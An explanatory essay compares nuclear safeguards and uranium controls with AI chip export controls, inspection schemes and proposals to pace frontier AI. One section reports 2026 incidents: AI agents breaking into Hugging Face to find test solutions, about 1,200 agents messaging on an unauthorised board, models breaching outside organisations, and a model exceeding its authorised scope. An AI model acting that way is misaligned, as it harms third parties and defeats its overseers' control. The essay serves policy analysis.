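If a plant starts the year with 200 kilograms of plutonium, receives 8,000, ships 7,950 and ends with 238, its material unaccounted for is 12 kilograms, or one and a half significant quantities. Someone may have stolen it, or the gap may be an error, because the plant measures plutonium in liquids, powders and scrap, and some of it sticks to the pipes.

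If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.5% of the year's receipts, or 40 kilograms, a gap of 12 kilograms is unremarkable. Inspectors who tolerate a false alarm in 5% of checks would investigate only gaps above 66 kilograms. To have a 95% chance of noticing a theft, they would need the thief to take:

3.29 × 40 kg ≈ 132 kg, or more than 16 significant quantities

More frequent checks let inspectors detect smaller thefts. About 667 kilograms pass through the plant in a month, so the same percentage error comes to 3.3 kilograms, and the smallest theft that inspectors would probably notice falls to about 11 kilograms. A thief could still take a little every month. The IAEA calls this protracted diversion, as opposed to abrupt diversion, in which someone removes a significant quantity at once.

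Inspectors therefore add seals and cameras. They also look for forged records, dummy fuel assemblies, and material that an operator has borrowed from another site for the inspection. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2026) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

All of this depends on the host government letting inspectors in. After US and Israeli strikes in June 2025, Iran stopped admitting them to the bombed nuclear sites. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026), the IAEA reported in November 2026 that it still could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of Iranian highly enriched uranium. At 60% enrichment, close to weapons grade, that stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

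The agency also doesn't know exactly where one of Iran's declared enrichment plants, at Isfahan, is, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency's inspectors had planned to visit it on the day the bombing began.

Accounting for nuclear material fails once a government withdraws its consent, as happened in Iran. Even so, the IAEA knew to a tenth of a kilogram how much uranium it had lost track of, and it could tell other governments as soon as it lost access. No international body keeps a comparable count of AI chips.

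### What inspecting chips would take

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because they are separate objects that inspectors can number. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. They say this could start immediately if governments granted access.

A more advanced method would verify a chip's location remotely. The chip would answer messages from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply would show the chip's maximum distance from that server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret digital key could fake its location.

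Inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that data centres keep a log of the work each chip does, and that inspectors re-run some of that work at a site both sides trust. The owner would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run.

A data centre with 50,000 H100s has 108 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 94 million at 30% of peak speed, so inspectors could rule one out by verifying just over 14 million, or about 13%. Over a full year the data centre has 438 million chip-hours, and they would have to verify 79%. Unverified hours at any other sites the owner had would count too. Nuclear accountancy still allows far less error, since one significant quantity in the imaginary plant was only 0.1% of the plutonium received in a year.

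The great majority of methods for checking how AI chips are used still needed years of research when Scher and Thiergart reviewed them in November 2024. Inspectors could re-run work in a data centre that rival governments both trust, but this would be especially hard to arrange because the work could reveal military or commercial secrets. One of the more promising ideas was to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test a version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

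Nuclear inspection was not ready at the start either. Sastry and colleagues note that its rules developed over decades, often in response to international crises. Scher and Thiergart point out that export controls keep chips in a smaller number of countries, so fewer governments might have to agree to admit chip inspectors.

### Leverage beyond market share

A supplier's power depends on its market share and on how long a buyer can cope without it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists four other factors: the cost of switching, the time a buyer needs to test and approve a new supplier, the buyer's inventory, and the time it takes to build new capacity.

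Chip suppliers have more power over their customers because switching to another supplier can be slow and expensive. A company that replaces its AI chips may have to rewrite software and retrain engineers, even if the new chips are just as fast. Chip factories take a long time to approve some chemicals, so a shortage of even a cheap one can stop production.

Inventories and new factories weaken that hold over time, because export restrictions encourage buyers to stockpile, find substitutes and subsidise their own producers. As a simple approximation:

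period of leverage ≈ time to build replacement supply − time that existing stocks last

If a buyer needs five years to replace its supplier and has a two-year stock, the supplier can pressure it for about three years. Chips lose their value faster than uranium, so a stock protects a chip buyer for less time than it protects a state that already has enough bomb material. A state without enough material is under pressure until it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium itself. Chip suppliers therefore have the advantage in this comparison until restricted buyers have built their own industries.

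### The questions that divide the two cases

People who agree on how all this works can still disagree about which technology is easier to control, because they expect different answers to these questions:

- Did controls on uranium and enrichment stop governments that were determined to build a bomb, or did most countries hold back for other reasons?
- Can the few countries that supply chips and chipmaking tools agree on rules and keep to them for longer than nuclear suppliers did?
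- Will governments refuse to sell chips when doing so costs their own companies money?
- How many chips reach banned buyers through smuggling? A few thousand would make little difference to who can train a leading model, but hundreds of thousands would.
- Can a developer that is not allowed to buy the best chips rent them from a cloud company in another country?
- How soon can China produce enough advanced chips, memory and lithography machines of its own?
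- How quickly does the computing needed for a given capability fall, and how well can developers train on older chips or across scattered sites?
- How long can the leading developers keep their weights secret, and how soon does someone publish a model that is just as capable?
- Would the United States and China let foreign inspectors into their data centres?

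## The case that chip controls leave the leading developers' own systems untouched

Suppose the United States and its partners enforced chip controls perfectly, and no restricted buyer ever obtained another advanced chip. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would still have theirs. This matters to people whose main fear is misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues ends its developers did not intend, because a misaligned system could come from any of these companies. Their argument goes like this:

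1. Export controls determine which other companies and countries get advanced chips.
2. The developers closest to building a dangerous system already have those chips, and they bought them legally.
3. Misalignment comes from how a developer trains and supervises a system, so it can arise wherever someone builds one.
4. Therefore, stopping proliferation (the spread of dangerous AI to more states and groups) does not make the leading developers' own systems any safer.

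Supporters of chip controls largely accept the first premise. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap with the United States. That claim doesn't address what the leader builds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in June 2026, when he listed chip export controls with transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs and wrote that these policies "are not enough".

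Nuclear controls have a similar gap, since international inspectors work mainly in countries without nuclear weapons. But a stockpile of plutonium does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas an AI system that can write code and operate computers may do harm while its developer still believes the system is under control.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, though. Every additional developer near the frontier is another chance for something to go wrong, so keeping one out does lower the total risk. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of building a dangerously misaligned system, the probability that at least one of them does so is:

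P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, Amodei counted three to five American companies that could build frontier or near-frontier models, and one Chinese company. With five American developers, one Chinese developer and a *p* of 10%, chosen only for illustration, the total risk is 47%. Shutting out the Chinese developer would cut it to 41%, and halving the risk at each American company instead would cut it to 30%.

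These figures assume that each company's chance of failure is independent of the others'. But developers use similar methods, so a flaw at one may well be present at all of them, and excluding one developer would then help less. It would help more if the excluded developer were unusually careless. Either way, most of the risk in this example comes from companies that export controls don't restrict.

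### Whether a protected lead slows the leaders or hurries them

Chip controls may still affect how carefully the leading developers work, because a company decides how fast to move partly based on the competitors behind it.

A long lead could let a developer slow down without losing its place. Amodei told ChinaTalk that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". By September 2026 he wanted the industry to slow down, and chip controls had become part of his plan. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he argued "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment would help stop China from overtaking in the meantime. Scher and Thiergart write that if export controls and very strong security preserved such a lead,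 Washington could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law alone, at least in the short term, without fearing that someone else would build it first.

This plan fails if a rival can steal the models. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but not a capable state.

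The lead also has to be long enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. That is at most half the time Amodei wants. The gap may have grown since. In September 2026, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, thought China was too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the American lead.

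A protected lead could also make the leading developers hurry. Chip controls hold back Chinese companies, but they don't reduce competition among American ones. If OpenAI stops for six months, Anthropic or Google can pass it, however far behind China is. And if everyone expects a lead to shrink as China builds its own chips, whoever holds it may want to use it quickly. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump turned down Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". A government that believes this would rather use its lead to finish first than to run safety tests.

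Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone makes the leading developers use their lead for safety. So far, the US government has mostly left that choice to the companies.

### What happened inside well-supplied laboratories in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

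OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a set of hacking problems, using versions less inclined to refuse. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, OpenAI wrote that the models had become extremely focused on solving the test and concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, also investigated the attack and described it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) as mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Mowshowitz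 adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to this board for months and noticed only after the break-in.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its own models (Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed model it used internally) had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The company later reported a fourth case. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

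In late September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By 26 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, so customers waited less than two months longer for a new model.

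All of these developers had legally obtained plenty of chips. No smuggler or foreign rival played a part, and even perfect export controls would not have prevented any of the incidents. The incidents are therefore good evidence for the argument's second premise.

These incidents are weaker evidence of how dangerous misalignment is. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had asked the models to hack and had made them less likely to refuse, so the surprise was their choice of target. Anthropic's tests were set up wrongly. Better containment might have prevented both without any change to the models' goals. The findings about GPT-6.1 Astra bear more directly on misalignment because they concern the model's tendency to exceed its instructions. None of the incidents came close to the catastrophe that MIRI fears, but Amodei warned in September that more capable misaligned agents could cause hundreds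 of billions of dollars in damage within six to twelve months.

The record is also one-sided because it consists largely of what American companies chose to publish. Chinese developers may have had similar incidents without announcing them.

### Three plans for restraining the leaders through chips

The leading developers depend on the same chip supply chain as everyone else, so a government that can refuse chips to a Chinese company could, in principle, refuse them to OpenAI or require inspections as a condition of sale. Three proposals show how that might work.

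The MIRI draft agreement is the strictest. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations, one-twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would face no oversight. Developers could keep using existing models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

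To enforce these limits, governments would have to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their current owners, with inspectors inside. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Governments would update a register of the chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction.

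The limit of 16 follows from the training limits. MIRI assumes that chips use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed compared with 16-bit numbers, and run at half of their maximum speed. Sixteen H100s would then perform:

16 × 2 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate, sixteen H100s reach 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner who stays below the limit can therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. The draft also limits a cluster's total memory, to make it harder to train one model across many small groups of chips.

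Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, including testing, packaging and the production of high-bandwidth memory. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally trade finished chips with one another, but the United States and China would both have to approve sales of chipmaking equipment.

MIRI also wants to ban research into better training methods. It cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to give the same protection. The ban would be hard to police, but MIRI estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

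Belfield wants safer development, not a halt. His Secure Chips Agreement has four phases:

- Manufacturers give each advanced chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry.
- Owners record every transfer, and auditors make random checks.
- Manufacturers build security features into the chips themselves.
- Governments use the agreement to reinforce the safety rules of a new International AI Agency.

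Chip controls would restrain the leading developers only through domestic regulation, which they would have to accept to keep buying chips in bulk. Developers would have to notify their government before a very large training run. Later rules might require a risk assessment or approval before the run, and regulators could eventually block the release of a model that failed independent tests. To detect secret training, an auditor could send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to return a solution in time might be in use for an unreported run. The auditor could run this check without seeing any of the owner's data.

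Al Ramiah and colleagues call their system for halting large training runs a "pause button", and it combines three kinds of control. Technical controls would work inside the hardware, for example by capping the number of operations, limiting which chips can connect to each other, or making a chip stop without a valid licence. Traceability controls would record where chips and important materials go and who buys them. Regulatory controls would cover exports and the number of chips factories can make.

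They compare the system with income tax. Lawmakers define what people owe, employers withhold much of it before paying wages, and auditors look for cheating afterwards. A cap built into a chip resembles withholding, because it prevents the violation instead of punishing it. They mention two possible triggers, a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) or a training run of 10²⁵ operations.

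### What would have to be true for these plans to work

The most immediate difficulty is that cutting off new chips would not stop the next training run, which could use chips already in data centres. At the speed MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s would pass its limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours.

MIRI therefore insists on tracking down existing chips. It rejects the objection that new production will soon dwarf them, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. It thinks inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000 and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find, although it would limit unmonitored clusters to 16. Even if the search succeeded, a government could expel the inspectors and start training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make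 them might extend that delay to a decade or more, but MIRI rejected this option so that people could keep using existing models safely.

Belfield's plan and the pause button rely more on features that chips do not yet have. MIRI expects secure on-chip controls to take another two to five years to develop, and one to two more to add to existing chips if governments already know where those chips are. Until then, human inspectors would have to do the job of those controls.

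All three plans also need the US government to restrain its own companies. Taiwan or the Netherlands could in principle withhold supplies instead, but neither is likely to risk its relations with the United States to slow down OpenAI.

The United States has accepted limits on its strength before. MIRI cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States scrapped warships, and the START treaty of 1991, which required it and the Soviet Union to retire thousands of warheads. Congress also passed a law in 1998 to make American companies comply with the Chemical Weapons Convention. These precedents show that the United States can restrain its military and its industry, but in each case other powers also accepted limits.

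On AI, the United States has moved in the other direction. Belfield planned to build on the 2023 executive order about reporting large training runs, but by September 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues called it the "former" executive order. His plan has therefore lost its domestic legal basis, at least at the federal level.

MIRI considers Chinese participation essential, and its proposed agreement would give China a veto from the start. In return for joining, China and other members could buy AI chips freely for permitted uses. The United States would give up its export controls on chips, and its technological lead, in exchange for inspection rights. As of mid-2025, MIRI judged that neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

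Belfield's proposal could start without China and offer it chips as a reward for joining later, though chips become a weaker incentive as China makes more of its own. The export controls that give Washington its leverage also make its motives look suspect. Alberto reports that after Amodei's September essay, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and protect American dominance. That reaction isn't surprising, since Amodei wanted tighter chip controls on China as part of the slowdown.

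### The White House accord and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The United States has chosen a much lighter approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies that train and deploy frontier models agreed to monitor them for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor and give oversight to an independent board committee.

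These commitments apply where they are needed, inside the leading laboratories. An outside auditor might have noticed the agents' message board sooner. But the accord created no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also has no common auditor or testing method, so companies may apply different standards. The accord also does not use the chip supply chain for enforcement. Nvidia signed it but did not promise to stop selling chips to a company that fails an audit.

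The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to a timetable for implementing the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form the internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. A new federal group, the Super Intelligence Force, is also preparing a report on AI's risks and opportunities. It has 120 days from its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the report is due at about the start of February.

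The accord covers how carefully each company works but leaves each free to decide how fast to go. Two months earlier, in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They warned that AI might soon speed up its own development beyond people's ability to understand or control it, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone.

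Amodei signed the letter, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it. The letter asks for the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now, which helps explain its wide support. The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing the tools themselves.

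The companies have since taken small steps. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that OpenAI has agreed to allow some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company and check its safety practices. On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay proposing a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to help build its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejected a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

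Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much these steps would delay dangerous capabilities. As Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, his group's model gives these median delays:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
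| Anthropic's trial waiting period of 14 days, if kept throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate, and he says the uncertainty about the longer waiting period is high. But even if the true delays were several times longer, they would be short compared with the "many years" he believes developers need to make superintelligent AI safe.

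Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about chip controls largely because they disagree about how long safety will take. If one or two years are enough, controls that keep China that far behind could give American developers the time they need, provided that something makes them use it for safety. If safety takes many years, chip controls can't protect a lead for long enough. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research at once, to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

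## What control of uranium and enrichment achieved after 1944

If governments have more power over AI chips than they ever had over uranium, they must have more than the United States and Britain had at the end of 1945, when the two countries controlled almost all the uranium being mined. That control did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in August 1949.

### The attempt to buy up the world's uranium

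In June 1944, the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium and thorium, a metal that a reactor can convert into another bomb material. Major General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, chaired the trust. The two governments wanted ore for their own weapons and to keep it from the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum in New Mexico, the Manhattan Project moved tens of millions of dollars through Groves's personal bank account to hide the spending from Congress. The money paid for mineral rights and a secret survey of the world's deposits.

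The richest ore, from the Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo, was at least 65% uranium oxide, when 0.03% was a good grade at most mines. Belgium signed a long-term supply treaty with the United States and Britain in September 1944. Zeman writes in *Czech Uranium and Stalin's Bomb* that the world had three known sources of uranium during the war, and that Groves controlled the Congolese and Canadian ones by the end of 1943. The third was Jáchymov, in German-occupied Czechoslovakia.

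The best-known figure for the Trust's success comes from a secret letter of 3 December 1945. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, reported that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of output from the countries then producing uranium. He gave lower figures for ore that nobody had developed yet:

| Kind of ore | Held by the Trust's group | Held by others |
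|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits ready for early development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, whatever the cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

If the Trust counts as one supplier, its share of output alone gives a Herfindahl index of at least 97², or 9,409. Only EUV lithography scores higher among the steps in the chip supply chain compared earlier. Measured by market share, the word "ever" is therefore wrong for most of that chain.

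Groves called his numbers rough and told Washington that complete control of the world's uranium was impossible. But he thought Soviet ore was far inferior and would probably stay in the ground unless Moscow ignored the cost of mining it. He considered Sweden, Argentina, Brazil, China and Portuguese West Africa as possible future sources, but did not mention Germany or Czechoslovakia, which had secretly agreed ten days earlier to sell its uranium to the Soviet Union.

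### Where the Soviet Union found its uranium

Soviet geologists had looked for uranium for decades and found little. Nearly all the known deposits were in Central Asia, and most were poor and scattered, according to *Soviet uranium boosters* (Mellor, 2021). In the spring of 1945, the secret police, who ran the mines, counted only 430 tons of available ore. If that ore was 1 to 2% uranium, as much Soviet ore was, it contained between four and nine tons of the metal. The main atomic laboratory in Moscow had about seven tons of uranium oxide at the time.

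The Soviet Union's first large supply of uranium came from Germany. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes how the Soviet physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin followed a trading company's records to a town called Neustadt. The Soviet zone had ten towns of that name, and they found more than 100 tons of uranium oxide at a leather tannery in the last one they searched. Another team found nearly 100 tons at a plant in Oranienburg that American aircraft had heavily bombed.

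In total, Soviet teams took about 300 tons of uranium oxide and other compounds out of Germany. These probably contained about 250 tons of uranium. Groves had assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so the Soviet Union already had more than twice his minimum when he wrote his letter. Its first research reactor needed 46 tons of uranium and its first plutonium-producing reactor needed 150, so the German stock was enough for both.

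Some of this material had come from the Belgian Congo, the source that Groves most wanted to control. Germany had acquired it before the Trust existed, and buying the mines' output gave the Trust no control over ore they had already sold.

The second source was the Ore Mountains, on the border between Czechoslovakia and Germany. The Red Army occupied the Jáchymov mines in August 1945. Under the secret treaty of 23 November, the Soviet Union became the only buyer of Czechoslovak uranium, at a price covering costs plus a normal profit. It could also appoint the mines' technical director. Zeman notes that this agreement resembled the Belgian one. Soviet officials may have copied the Belgian agreement, since Stalin's spies had kept him well informed about the Manhattan Project.

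Europe's richest uranium deposits lay across the border from Jáchymov in Saxony, in the Soviet occupation zone, but nobody knew this in August 1945. Mining in Saxony began in April 1946 and yielded only 17.2 tons of uranium that year, according to Wismut, the company that now cleans up the sites. By 1950 or 1951, about 200,000 people worked in the Saxon operation. At Jáchymov, nearly half of the 7,966 workers in 1948 were German prisoners of war, and the Czechoslovak government began sending convicts there the following year. Groves had been right that the Soviet Union could overcome its uranium shortage only by disregarding costs, but he had not expected it to do so.

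Wismut says the 1949 bomb used uranium from the Ore Mountains, while Oleynikov finds that seized German stocks made up most of the early reactor fuel. Oleynikov's figures are more persuasive for the first bomb, because the seized uranium was enough for the reactors' first loads and the new mines produced little in 1946. The mines mattered more for the later arsenal. Eastern Europe produced about two-thirds of all Soviet uranium, according to *Uranium production in Eastern Europe and its environmental impact*. *Uranium industry of eastern Germany* reports that East Germany alone produced two-thirds as much uranium as the United States between 1946 and 1990.

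The Soviet Union did not find a rich and secure uranium deposit on its own territory until 1963. Mellor argues that the Soviet nuclear arsenal matched the American one in the 1970s only after this deposit came into use. Scarce ore may therefore have limited the number of Soviet weapons for two decades, though it did not prevent the first one.

### How the ore monopoly misled its owners

American intelligence analysts relied on a supposed uranium shortage to predict when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes how their forecasts got worse. In October 1946 they expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1953 was the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated that forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test. British intelligence came closer, forecasting January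 1951, but also relied mainly on the supposed shortage.

The analysts had evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium of that purity was to turn uranium ore into metal. Shipping papers showed that some of it went to the Soviet uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow. Each month's shipments were enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal, so less than three months of shipments could have supplied the first load of the plutonium-producing reactor.

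In June 1947 the analysts recognised that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. This was the best evidence that the ore monopoly had failed, but their confidence in the monopoly led them to discount it. They rejected the idea of two reactors because they estimated that Soviet uranium reserves were too small to support such a project. That estimate came from pre-war geological surveys, and by 1946 Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Ural Mountains that Western analysts did not know about.

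New information did not change the CIA's forecast of when the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb. In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* of July 1948, analysts accepted that they had underestimated Soviet uranium reserves, and they increased the number of bombs they expected by 1955. They still thought the first one would most likely come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. Burr points out in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* that CIA analysts circulated the same forecast even after the test, three days before President Truman announced it.

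It is harder to say how long the ore monopoly delayed the Soviet bomb. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, believed that the uranium from Germany saved him a year. On that estimate, the Trust might have delayed the bomb by about another year if its members had also secured the German stock. The United States took about three years from the start of the Manhattan Project to its first test, and the Soviet Union took four from Stalin's order for an all-out effort in August 1945. But spies saved Soviet scientists time and the war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, so the extra year can't be attributed to a lack of ore alone.

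### From ore to enrichment

Uranium ore soon became easier to find, partly because the American and British governments paid for exploration. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for American nuclear weapons, expected to receive more than twice as much uranium in 1955 as in 1953, according to its *Summary of Semiannual Status Report to the President* for the end of 1953. Time magazine reported that a congressional committee had concluded the armed forces could have as many bombs as they thought necessary if they gave several years' notice. Once ore was plentiful, the main barrier to making bombs was the need for plants that could turn it into bomb material.

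For about 30 years after the war, the United States had a near-monopoly on selling enriched uranium in the West. Its plants used gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium hexafluoride through thousands of porous barriers and consumes huge amounts of electricity. Few countries could afford to build such a plant just to fuel their power stations. The United States offered them enriched uranium if they agreed to use it only for peaceful purposes and accept inspections. A customer that built its reactors around American fuel had a strong reason to keep to those terms.

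The near-monopoly ended in the 1970s. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop centrifuges together, and their company, Urenco, became a commercial supplier. France and several partners founded a rival company, Eurodif, in 1973 and opened a large diffusion plant in 1979. The Soviet Union also began enriching uranium for Western power companies. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new orders because it had committed all its capacity, which gave customers another reason to find other suppliers.

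The United States had a strong position in the market for reactor fuel, but it was much less able to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Britain, France and China all built enrichment plants for their own weapons programmes while the United States held that position, and China used highly enriched uranium in its first nuclear test, in 1964. Most countries did not need enrichment to build their first weapons. Of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, only China, South Africa and Pakistan began with enriched uranium. The first American, Soviet, British, French, Indian and North Korean tests used plutonium, and Israel's first weapons are believed to have used it too.

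Centrifuges then made enrichment easier to hide. They use a small fraction of the electricity that diffusion needs, and a few thousand of them fit inside an ordinary-looking industrial building. German and Austrian scientists had helped develop the modern design in the Soviet Union after the war. According to Oleynikov, Max Steenbeck was a pioneer of the method, and Gernot Zippe, whom the project recruited from a prisoner-of-war camp, led the experiments. Zippe returned to the West in 1956 and reproduced the work there.

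The design spread further when it leaked from the European companies that had broken the American near-monopoly. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor on the Urenco project. He went home in 1975 with centrifuge drawings and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium by the early to mid-1980s.

From the late 1980s Khan's network sold centrifuge designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Iran's first centrifuges copied the Pakistani model. Libya bought a weapon design and parts for thousands of centrifuges but never got an enrichment plant running. In October 2003 Western governments stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme two months later, and Khan confessed on television in February 2004. Libya's failure shows that a country with money and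 a willing seller still needed engineers who could make the machines work.

About 15 states have operated enrichment plants. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China did so before 1970. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Pakistan, India, Argentina, Brazil, Iran and North Korea followed. The total is higher if it includes countries such as Iraq and South Korea, which enriched only small amounts.

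Six of the ten later states (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, Argentina, Brazil and Iran) have not built a bomb. Perhaps few states wanted one, so the small number of nuclear powers does not by itself measure how well supply controls worked.

### Whether the great powers could stop suppliers from competing

Political scientist Eliza Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that whether a state that wants a nuclear weapon can get one depends largely on competition between the countries that sell reactors and enrichment or reprocessing plants. A buyer can use this competition to obtain lower prices, better equipment and looser conditions, including weaker checks on military use. A supplier that insists on strict safeguards may lose the contract to a less strict competitor.

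She illustrates the buyer's advantage with the number of ways to choose *r* rival bidders from *n* suppliers:

C(n, r) = n! ÷ (r! × (n − r)!)

A buyer who plays four suppliers against each other at a time has 210 possible groups to choose from when there are ten suppliers, but only five groups when there are five suppliers. Counting groups exaggerates the effect somewhat, since ten suppliers can make only ten separate offers, but it shows why removing even a few sellers can weaken a buyer's position.

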